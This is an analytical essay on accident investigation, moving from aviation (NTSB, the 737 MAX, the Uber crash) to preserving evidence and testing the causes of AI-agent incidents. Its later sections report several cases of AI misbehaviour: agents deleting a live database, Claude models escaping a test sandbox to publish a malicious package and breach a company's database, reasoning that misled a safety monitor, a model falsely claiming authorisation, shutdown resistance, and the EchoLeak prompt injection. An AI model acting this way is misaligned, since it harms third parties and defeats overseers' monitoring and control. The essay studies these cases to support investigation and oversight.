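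According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and each year investigates some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot employ an expert on every engine and aircraft, so it gives party status to manufacturers and other organisations that can supply technical specialists. Lawyers and people involved in claims may not take part. Parties must follow the NTSB's instructions, and a party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the agency its findings. The NTSB can expel a party that withholds information or disrupts the investigation. In April 2018, it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash because the company had published its own account of the cause.

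When an accident happens abroad, the manufacturer's staff join the investigation as advisers to their own country's representative. Under Annex 13, they must share all the relevant information they have and may not disclose findings without the investigating country's consent.

**Working groups and tests.** Specialists from the NTSB and the parties form groups on subjects such as structures, engines, recorders and maintenance. They extract data from the recorders, interview witnesses and examine broken parts. Only the NTSB may decide when and how to test the evidence. This matters because some tests destroy the part, and a manufacturer working alone could choose the test most favourable to itself.

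**Factual reports and analysis.** Each group writes a report of the facts, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB publishes it. The NTSB tells the parties in its form for them that its staff conduct the analysis that follows independently. The parties may still submit their own view of the cause, which also becomes public.

In the UPS case, these submissions exposed a dispute. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reported that UPS had never required the detailed inspections that might have revealed a failing bearing in the engine mount, although Boeing had recommended them years earlier. UPS replied that Boeing had wrongly said a bearing failure would not endanger the flight. At hearings in May 2026, officials from Boeing and the FAA admitted that they had misunderstood the risk. The first tier's analysis of the bearing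 had been wrong. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company had all contributed.

**Probable cause and contributing factors.** The NTSB's board adopts the final report at a public meeting. The report names one or more probable causes and usually several contributing factors. Annex 13 defines contributing factors broadly enough to include decisions made years earlier and far from the aircraft. A country should publish its final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. In July 2026, Funk wrote that the NTSB might not publish its report on the UPS crash until late 2026 or early 2027.

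**Recommendations.** Investigators can recommend safety measures at any stage of an investigation. A country that receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days, explaining what it will do or why it will do nothing. Investigators cannot order anyone to act, so their influence depends on publicity and on a regulator that can give orders.

Each of these steps has weaknesses. The manufacturer has the most technical knowledge but also the greatest interest in the outcome. RAND warned of this conflict in the NTSB's party system in a study published in 2000, and recommended using outside experts more. Governments can also interfere. ICAO acknowledged in March 2026 that some investigations had ended early or passed to other organisations, so the safety report was delayed or never appeared. It adopted guidance, applicable from November 2028, under which a country with a conflict of interest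 can delegate the investigation or invite observers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and both crashes involved the same software. The 19 weeks between the crashes show how a manufacturer and a regulator acted when they had largely identified the cause.

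The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. It relied on a single sensor, and it could act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air jet, the sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high.

Searchers recovered the flight data recorder three days after the crash. The data showed the sensor error and more than 20 automatic nose-down commands. They also showed that another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before, and had landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moves the stabiliser on the tail. Within about a week, Boeing and the FAA had good evidence of attribution and an outline of the mechanism. The organisational cause was still unknown, namely why Boeing had designed the software this way and why the FAA had approved it.

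Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency order the next day. Both told pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Neither mentioned MCAS, which was also missing from the pilots' manual. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines a few days later. Indonesia's investigators published their preliminary report on 28 November, within the 30 days that Annex 13 now recommends for accidents that attract great public attention.

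#### The FAA's risk estimate

On 3 December, the FAA completed a risk assessment, which a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives made public a year later. The agency estimated that, without a change to the software, the fleet would have about 15.4 fatal crashes over its lifetime, assuming some 4,800 aircraft in service. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

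A rough calculation shows how that decision could have seemed tolerable. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, 4,800 aircraft will fly for 144,000 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft flying for 19 weeks add up to about 110 aircraft-years. The chance of another crash in that time would then be:

15.4 × 110 ÷ 144,000 ≈ 1.2%

The estimate depended heavily on how pilots would behave. According to the committee's chairman, the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within about ten seconds. By then, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. That record did not support a failure rate as low as 1%, although two cases are too few for a reliable rate and later crews had the emergency order to guide them. If one crew in ten failed, rather than one in a hundred, the expected number of crashes would be about ten times higher.

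The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the order instructed, but they could not turn the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. The power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, EASA the day after, and the FAA on 13 March. The model did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

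#### What a stricter duty might have changed

A stricter duty might have helped most before the first crash. In 2017, Boeing discovered that a warning light meant to show pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. The company decided this was not a safety problem, planned to correct it in a later update, and did not tell the FAA for about 13 months, until after the Lion Air crash. Under a rule that depends on what the manufacturer "determines", Boeing's decision meant it had nothing to report. The Indonesian investigators later listed the missing warning among nine contributing factors, because a working one could have led mechanics to the faulty sensor after the previous flight.

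Boeing's records also contained evidence about the assumption behind the risk estimate. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS about four times as much power to move the stabiliser, and key FAA certification staff did not know of the change. Investigators in Congress and the Department of Transportation reported these facts in 2020. A duty to examine the organisational cause promptly after the first crash could have revealed them before the second.

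There are good reasons for doubt, though. The FAA had an alarming risk estimate by early December and still did not ground the 737 MAX. EASA's guidance would have called for identifying a cause and assessing the risk at about the same time, and the FAA's assessment might have satisfied it. EASA itself let the aircraft fly until two days after the second crash.

An investigation would therefore have had to establish the mechanism and also test whether ordinary crews, facing several alarms at once, reacted correctly 99 times out of 100. Investigators could probably have completed this simulator testing in weeks. In September 2019, six months after the second crash, the NTSB, which represented the United States in both investigations, recommended that the FAA ensure manufacturers consider the effect of multiple alarms on pilots.

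Independent investigators were also slow to finish. Indonesia published its final report within a year, but Ethiopia took more than three and a half years. The NTSB then complained that the Ethiopian report had left out the agency's comments on the crew's actions, although Annex 13 requires investigators to include a participating country's comments in the text or append them.

### The Uber crash: the method applied to machine learning

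On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB, which also investigates some road accidents, examined the crash using the same method it uses in aviation. Its final report, adopted in November 2019, is one of the most thorough public accounts of a death caused in part by a machine-learning system.

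The car had recorded what its sensors detected and how the software classified it. The investigators reconstructed the final seconds with help from Uber's engineers.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified the object as a bicycle |
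| 1.5 | Classified it as "other" again and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle, directly in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

The NTSB identified several design choices behind these events. The software could not classify someone as a pedestrian unless the person was near a crosswalk. Each time it changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

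The report explains the mechanism well, but the mechanism lies mostly in ordinary code around the learned parts of the system. The report does not explain what in the training made the classifier alternate between labels. It did not need to, because a system that kept track of the object's movement and braked promptly could have tolerated the changing labels.

Uber also ran revised software on the sensor data from the crash, a kind of test that aircraft investigators can rarely run. It told the NTSB that the new version identified a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before. Uber did the test itself, so the result deserves some caution, but the test shows how investigators can use recorded data to check whether a change would have mattered.

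The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB also listed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing risk. Managers rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its cars a few months before the crash. The NTSB criticised Arizona as well, for insufficient oversight of the tests.

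The choice of label still matters. Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the company's decisions only as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and decided not to charge Uber. The probable cause is the least useful part of the report, because people who watch an automated system for hours predictably lose attention.

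The NTSB made six recommendations, including that Uber complete a safety management system and that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept those assessments voluntary and instead issued its crash-reporting order in 2021.

### Has the system made flying safer?

Flying has become far safer while this system has been in place. The MIT researchers Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly a 39-fold drop.

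Some safety improvements can be traced to investigations of a particular kind of crash. Between 1964 and 1985, wind shear, a sudden change in wind near the ground, caused or contributed to 26 major American accidents, which killed 620 people. Investigators identified the pattern, researchers developed ways to detect wind shear, and the FAA required airlines to install warning equipment and train their crews. Such accidents have since become very rare. This is stronger evidence that investigations improve safety than the overall trend is, because it traces one cause from its discovery to its remedy.

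It is still hard to say how much of the general improvement in safety comes from investigations. Engines, navigation, weather forecasts, simulators and cockpit warnings all improved over the same decades. Nearly every country adopted Annex 13, so there is no comparable group of countries without it. Investigators' recommendations also helped to spread some of the new technology, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

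The first tier is even harder to evaluate. The European Commission's review of Regulation 376/2014 concluded that companies were submitting more, and more complete, reports, but the increase could reflect greater openness, more danger or both. Collecting reports also does not ensure that anyone analyses them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that between October 2021 and December 2024, aircraft had passed within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of helicopters there 15,214 times. The FAA had data that could have revealed the pattern, but it did not move the helicopter route.

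### Which conditions AI lacks

Airline accidents are rare enough for investigators to study each one closely. The airline association IATA counted 46 accidents, 7 of them fatal, in 40.6 million flights in 2024. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day, roughly the number of flights in 60 years at the 2024 rate. Only a tiny fraction of the answers do serious harm, but that could still be more cases than an agency the size of the NTSB can handle. If AI had a similar system, the first tier would have to handle nearly all the cases.

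Aircraft designs also stay in use for decades. Production of the MD-11, the type that crashed in Louisville, ended around 2000, but a finding about its engine mounts is still useful to everyone who flies one. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a report that took 12 months to explain one model's behaviour might appear after the developer had withdrawn that model. The Uber case suggests that some findings would still be useful. The company had changed its software before the NTSB reported, but the findings about supervision and risk assessment still applied. Findings about a training method or an agent's access rights could similarly apply to later models.

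The third missing condition is a licensing authority. Aviation investigators' recommendations are influential because the FAA or EASA can order a repair or ground a fleet. The EU's AI Office can restrict a general-purpose model, but no authority in the EU or the United States approves the design of such models before release. Some researchers have proposed an independent AI investigation board, but it would not fill that gap by itself.

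Licensing also gives investigators stated assumptions to check. To certify the 737 MAX, Boeing had to set out how pilots would respond if MCAS failed, and investigators could compare that assumption with what the crews actually faced. If an AI developer has never had to state how its coding agent should behave when it meets a live database, investigators must reconstruct the developer's assumptions from interviews and any internal messages that still exist.

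## Which records and models must be kept

The Uber investigation depended on data that the car had recorded, and airliners carry flight recorders so that investigators have such data. No law requires a general coding agent to have anything similar, so investigators have to work with whatever the developer and its customers kept. They can replay the task to learn what the agent tends to do, but they need a record of the original run to establish what it did that time.

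### What each causal question needs

The table lists the records that would help to explain the missing veterinary appointments.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, with written reasoning and exact times | Attribution and mechanism | Whether the agent issued a delete command, and what it wrote beforehand |
| Tool and network records | Attribution | Which account deleted the data, and how the database replied |
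| System prompt and settings | Mechanism | Whether a recent edit to the instructions encouraged the deletion |
| Model version and checkpoint | Mechanism | Whether the same model does it again |
| Safeguards in force | Mechanism and organisational cause | Whether a confirmation step failed or was switched off |
| Training records | Mechanism | Whether training rewarded the agent for clearing data to make tests pass |
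| Staff decisions | Organisational cause | Who read the tester's warning, and what they did about it |

Exact times matter most when the failure has another possible cause. If the appointments vanished at 3:41 p.m. and the colleague's clean-up script started at 3:42, the script did not delete them. A transcript that gives only the start and end of a two-hour session would not show which happened first. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they had to estimate the times of individual actions in the attack on Hugging Face for this reason.

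Developers have to log what their safeguards flag separately from the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous exchanges with contractors and also stopped the company from logging the exchanges the filters would have flagged. Anyone looking for those exchanges afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

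Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI (2026) reported losing part of its audit log, which records events such as a customer's staff creating an access key or deleting a project. During a move to new software in November 2025, engineers left out one setting, and a second fault disrupted the alarm that should have caught the mistake. OpenAI learned of the gap from customers in February. Its engineers fixed the logging in a little over two hours and rebuilt some of the missing entries, but they could not recover the details of who had performed each action. The company suggested that customers use their own records to fill the gap.

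A second copy held by someone else protects against such accidents. It also protects against tampering, since an agent with broad access might be able to alter the records of its own actions.

### The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

In their August 2025 framework, Ezell and colleagues start from possible causes and identify the records that could test them. System factors (in the model and its software) and contextual factors (in the task and its surroundings) lead to a cognitive error, which is the last step before the harm.

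In the veterinary case, the scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools) might have hidden the label that marked the database as live, which would be a system factor. An access key with too many permissions would be a contextual factor. The cognitive error could occur when the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and mistaking the database for a test copy would be an error of understanding.

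Most records help test only some of these ideas. Descriptions of the tools help with contextual factors, and a log of changes to the model helps with system factors. The model's written reasoning, its actions and their times help with all three classes, so they are the first things to save.

The framework also separates what a developer should report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks.

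| | In the incident report | Kept by the developer | Given to investigators on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Logs with sensitive details removed | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and session identifiers | Fuller logs |
| System | Exact version, public documentation and settings that are not sensitive | Training details, test results, safety measures and a list of changes for each version | These documents and, if the severity justifies it, the scaffolding code and access to the same model version |
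| Tools | Name, version, what the agent could do with each tool and what access it needed | Each action and reply, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after | The detailed records |

One of their examples is EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

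Public information supports only a partial diagnosis. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to stop the malicious input or the harmful output. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error may have been mistaking the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognising it as malicious and obeying anyway. The first error would call for better ways of marking where text comes from, and the second for changes to how the model responds to commands it has recognised as hostile.

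To tell them apart, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning may not reflect how the model actually produced its output. They would also need the change log for Copilot's defences, to judge whether the fix stops this kind of attack in general or only the reported version.

The framework is weakest on organisational causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow from an aviation method that includes management and supervision, but their list of records covers the product and its tests much better than the decisions of the people who released it. A developer could keep everything on the list and still lose the emails about the tester's warning. They also don't specify how long records should be kept.

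### The rule against altering the system

Article 73(6) of the AI Act is the closest equivalent in AI law to the rule that protects aircraft wreckage. Before informing the authorities, the developer of a high-risk system may not carry out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Read literally, this covers an engineer who changes the system to see what happens, but not one who simply repairs it. The European Commission's draft guidance reads it more widely, so that any change that could harm the authority's assessment requires notice. Its examples include:

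- updating software, replacing hardware or changing the configuration of a component directly involved in the incident
- overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools
- modifying log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms, if this makes it harder to reconstruct what happened.

Almost any useful repair would fall under the first example. The developer would therefore have to notify the authority before nearly every correction.

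The protection is still weak. The developer has to inform the authority but does not have to wait for a reply or keep a copy of the old system, so it could overwrite the evidence a minute after giving notice. The draft also doesn't mention logs that are deleted on an automatic schedule, and a developer could argue that letting the schedule run is not an alteration. Paragraph 6 concerns the period after a report, so it is unclear how far it protects evidence in the days before one.

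### Freezing a copy before the repair

A strict ban on changes would be dangerous. If an agent is deleting customers' databases, its developer should not leave it running while an official reads the notification. Article 73 itself requires corrective action without delay.

Unlike aircraft wreckage, software can be copied exactly before the original is repaired. In the veterinary case, the developer would first cut off the agent's access to live databases, which stops the harm without changing the agent. It would then copy the transcript, system prompt, settings, scaffolding and safeguards, and mark the checkpoint so that nobody deletes it. It should also record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. After that, it can change the live product freely.

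The checkpoint is usually easy to keep, since the weights of a model in service normally stay fixed and are already stored as files. Even a more complicated system need not stay offline for long to be preserved. According to OpenAI, responders found on 5 July 2026 that agents had compromised an internal server that supplied software packages. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident.

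A frozen copy does not contain the web pages the agent read or the state of the customer's database at the time, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of each tool. It also does not capture the load on the servers, which can change a model's output. Investigators can therefore usually expect a close but inexact replay.

Investigators also need permission and equipment to run the preserved copy of a model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but a duty to preserve models should include giving investigators a secure way to use them.

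### How long records last

Many developers delete transcripts quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

In 2026, Anthropic restricted that option for its most capable models, the Mythos class. It now keeps the data for 30 days even for customers with such agreements, then deletes it automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A legal duty to preserve evidence would therefore fit the existing policy.

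Keeping records for thirty days would be enough for the booking company, which noticed its loss the next morning, but not for a look-back review. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts for test runs in which Claude had reached the internet, and at first found incidents going back to April. In August it found another from January, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, the January record would have been gone by early March.

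Article 19 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A developer that kept logs for exactly six months would have lost the logs of the January incident as well.

Longer retention also helps investigators compare the failure with normal behaviour. Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

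Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep records for a default period, extend it if an investigation requires it, and set longer periods for riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account. This is better than one period for everything, because developers should keep records of a session in which an agent could delete a database for longer than records of a request for a recipe.

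### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping more records. Transcripts can contain medical questions, passwords and information about people who never used the system. A large archive also attracts thieves and may tempt the developer to use it for other purposes.

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but makes exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. A clear statutory duty to keep records would therefore remove much of the conflict with that right, provided it covered no more data than necessary. A broad preservation order is harder to defend. In May 2025, an American court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy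 choices. The company's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

Developers can intrude less on users' privacy by keeping full transcripts only for sessions connected to a report and by limiting who may open them. Anthropic records each instance of staff access in a log that the reviewers cannot change. Developers could also keep a list of an agent's commands for longer than the surrounding conversation. In the veterinary case, such a list might reveal other deleted databases without exposing what every customer typed.

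Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. If the average transcript is 400 kilobytes, 481 million of them take up about 192,000 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a plausible price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost under $4,000 a month. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would cost about $40 a month. Storing screenshots, video and hundreds of training checkpoints costs much more, as does guarding a valuable model against theft or maintaining the equipment to run it. But a developer with the money to train such a model can afford to keep the versions it releases.

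Trade secrets justify limiting who sees the evidence, but not destroying it. If investigators work on the developer's premises or through a special interface, the company can protect its training methods while letting others examine the evidence.

### Records in several hands

The developer often holds only part of the evidence. It may have the transcript of the veterinary session, while the booking company has the database log and a hosting company has the backups. Restoring the appointments could overwrite the log that shows who deleted them, so the developer should tell the customer at once what to save, before either of them starts repairs.

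A victim may have no contract with the developer. After the July attack, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' records, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own systems, but OpenAI had the agents' prompts and reasoning.

Records are most clearly divided between developer and deployer when the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. When a company runs such a model on its own computers, the developer normally receives no transcripts. The deployer controls the system prompt, tools, settings and safeguards, and may have trained the model further. The deployer therefore has to be the one required to keep session records, while the original developer keeps its training records and the released version. These cases are easier to investigate in one respect, because outsiders can download the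 released weights and run their own tests. Comparing a fingerprint of the deployer's files with that of the released version would show whether the deployer had changed them.

People who run open-weight models at home will often keep no records, and a duty to keep them would be intrusive and nearly impossible to enforce.

### A minimum preservation duty

A workable duty would require developers to keep records before anything goes wrong. For agents that can run commands, spend money or change other people's data, the developer would keep complete transcripts with exact times for six months. It would also keep a dated record of the system prompt, settings, safeguards and model version. It should keep records of its own pre-release tests for longer, perhaps two years, because they raise fewer privacy problems and the January incident took so long to find. The developer would keep each released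 checkpoint, the software needed to run it, and the related training records and safety decisions until two years after withdrawing the model. It would also regularly test that its logging works.

These periods are judgements. Nobody appears to have measured how long AI failures usually take to come to light.

Customers who want zero retention could store the session records themselves, if they agreed to keep them for the same period. Otherwise a zero-retention agreement would remove the evidence in the cases where the customer's data is most sensitive.

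A stricter duty, a hold, would start when a report describes a possible incident and gives enough detail to find the session. As with drug reports, the hold should start even if the first person to receive the report does not understand its importance. A complaint to the developer's chatbot should count as a report, and an alert from the developer's monitoring should also start a hold. The developer should not first have to decide that the incident is serious or that its system was responsible, because it may need the records to find out.

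Within 24 hours, the developer would suspend deletion of the session and closely related ones, freeze the system as described above, and preserve staff messages and test results about the same kind of failure. It would also send the customer a short list of things to save. The developer could stop ongoing harm immediately, but would copy the system before changing it.

For a minor complaint, the hold could end when the developer closes the case and records its reasons. If the incident has gone to an authority, the hold should last until the authority releases the evidence, as with an airline's documents after an accident. The authority should have to renew the hold every year or so, so that personal data doesn't stay in storage because an official forgot about it.

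Such a hold would not require the developer to investigate every complaint. A million transcripts of average size would take up 400 gigabytes and cost $8 a month to store at the same price. The duty would also be easy to enforce. If the booking company complained on Tuesday and the developer deleted the transcript on Friday, the authority could prove the violation from those two dates without showing what the transcript contained.

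## How the cause of an AI failure is tested

A developer that has kept the transcript and the checkpoint can replay the event thousands of times, change one detail at a time, go back through the model's training, and examine its internal activity. These methods answer different questions and differ greatly in cost, and each can give misleading results.

The fullest public example is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which Claude reached the internet during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a mock target and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package,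 and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

### Reading the transcript and questioning the model

Reading the transcript takes the least effort of any method and often establishes who took an action. The transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which covers almost 1,900 actions, leaves no doubt that the model uploaded the package. It is less reliable for explaining why the model did so, because a model's stated reasons may be incomplete or wrong.

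In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, largely accepted this explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Six weeks later, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

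In one of the tests behind this change, investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but during the task it ignored them or explained them away in its reasoning.

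Mythos 5's stated reasons also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when engineers showed it only the actions and their results. Human investigators could likewise judge the actions before they read the explanation.

Investigators can also cut off a transcript at some point, insert a question and collect the model's answers. The answers depend heavily on the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the investigators described the exchange as a private note. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When investigators asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that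 its actions were not permitted. A developer that stopped after the first question could report that its agent had acted on an honest misunderstanding.

Reading large numbers of transcripts requires automation, which introduces its own errors. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the January incident. A wider search covered 481 million, from which a first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The Next Web commented that almost no other developer could manage a search of that size. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts the software flagged but could not check every label by hand.

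### Replay and its arithmetic

Replaying a failure, by running the model again in the same situation, shows whether it was a freak event or something the model tends to do there. The equivalent test in drug safety is rechallenge, which means giving the patient the drug again. Removing the model or one of its instructions is equivalent to dechallenge, which means withdrawing the drug. A positive rechallenge adds a fixed 2 points on the Naranjo scale, which is used to assess whether a drug caused a reaction, whereas a developer can repeat a replay enough times to estimate how often the failure occurs.

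Suppose the developer in the veterinary case replays Monday's task 200 times in a copy of the booking company's system, and the agent deletes the live records in 24 of the runs, or 12%. The engineer's request had included the ambiguous phrase "clear out whatever is in the way". The developer removes the phrase and runs the task another 200 times. The agent now deletes the records in 3 runs, or 1.5%. The difference is 10.5 percentage points, and its 95% interval, the usual allowance for chance, is:

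10.5 ± 1.96 × √[(12 × 88 + 1.5 × 98.5) ÷ 200] ≈ 10.5 ± 4.8

The true difference is therefore probably between about 6 and 15 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain it, so the phrase is part of the cause. The phrase is not the whole cause, because the agent still deleted the records three times without it.

With 20 runs of each version, the developer might have seen two deletions with the phrase and none without it. That would be weak evidence that the phrase mattered, because two deletions unrelated to the phrase would both fall in the first group about one time in four. A developer that tests 20 irrelevant phrases at the 95% level should also expect one of them to look important by chance, so it should confirm any promising result with a new set of replays.

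Rare failures are much harder to reproduce. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replays is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If the developer knows that the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% at about 300,000 replays. If the developer has only seen it once in 100,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be 40 times lower, which would require about 12 million replays. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 300,000 replays would take 3 million hours of running time, or more than 340 years if the developer ran them one after another.

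Failing to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that the agent did not cause it. If 200 replays produce no deletions, the developer can rule out only deletion rates above roughly 1.5%. A popular agent with a much lower rate could still delete thousands of databases.

Investigators can save time by restarting the model shortly before the failure. Anthropic did this with an unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped. When investigators replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. Someone who read only the original transcript could have wrongly concluded that the model would reliably stop.

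Restarting from a late point in the session also has drawbacks. The model still reads its earlier misbehaviour, which may make it more likely to keep misbehaving. Another model usually has to invent the outside systems' replies, and may do it badly. Replays from the same point also tend to be similar, so even thousands of them may reveal little about the rest of the session.

### Changing one factor at a time

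Ablation shows which features of a situation the behaviour depends on. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used it to re-examine a well-known claim that AI models resist being shut down. The claim came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Its paper *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. Some readers took this as a sign of a survival drive.

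Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar set-up, in which a model fetches maths problems one at a time by issuing a command. The third problem comes with a notice that issuing the command again will shut the machine down, before the model has submitted its answers. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version and counted a run as non-compliant unless the model immediately issued the command.

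| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clarified instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. The researchers concluded that the models were trying to finish the maths task because it was unclear which instruction took priority. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought the set-up too ambiguous to reveal one.

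This is good evidence about the part of the mechanism that lies in the setting, but it does not show what in Gemini's training made it put the task first. The researchers changed more than one factor. The clarified instructions also told the model to keep issuing the command, because it had sometimes stopped without doing so, and this may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%. A perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

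A commenter on the post objected that a clear instruction might outweigh the model's reason for avoiding shutdown without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing its current task was enough to explain the results. I think the researcher is right about this experiment, but the commenter's worry applies to other situations without a clear instruction.

Later results show that removing the cause of a behaviour in one setting does not establish that the behaviour has gone from others. Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Clearer instructions reduced resistance without always ending it, and models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording and confirmed that it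 worked less well than DeepMind's own. In 2026, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* reported an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism, although the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task.

A behaviour can also depend on several factors at once. In the veterinary case, removing the agent's access key would stop the deletions but would not explain why the agent issued the command. The developer has to test the factors it controls as well as those it would prefer to blame.

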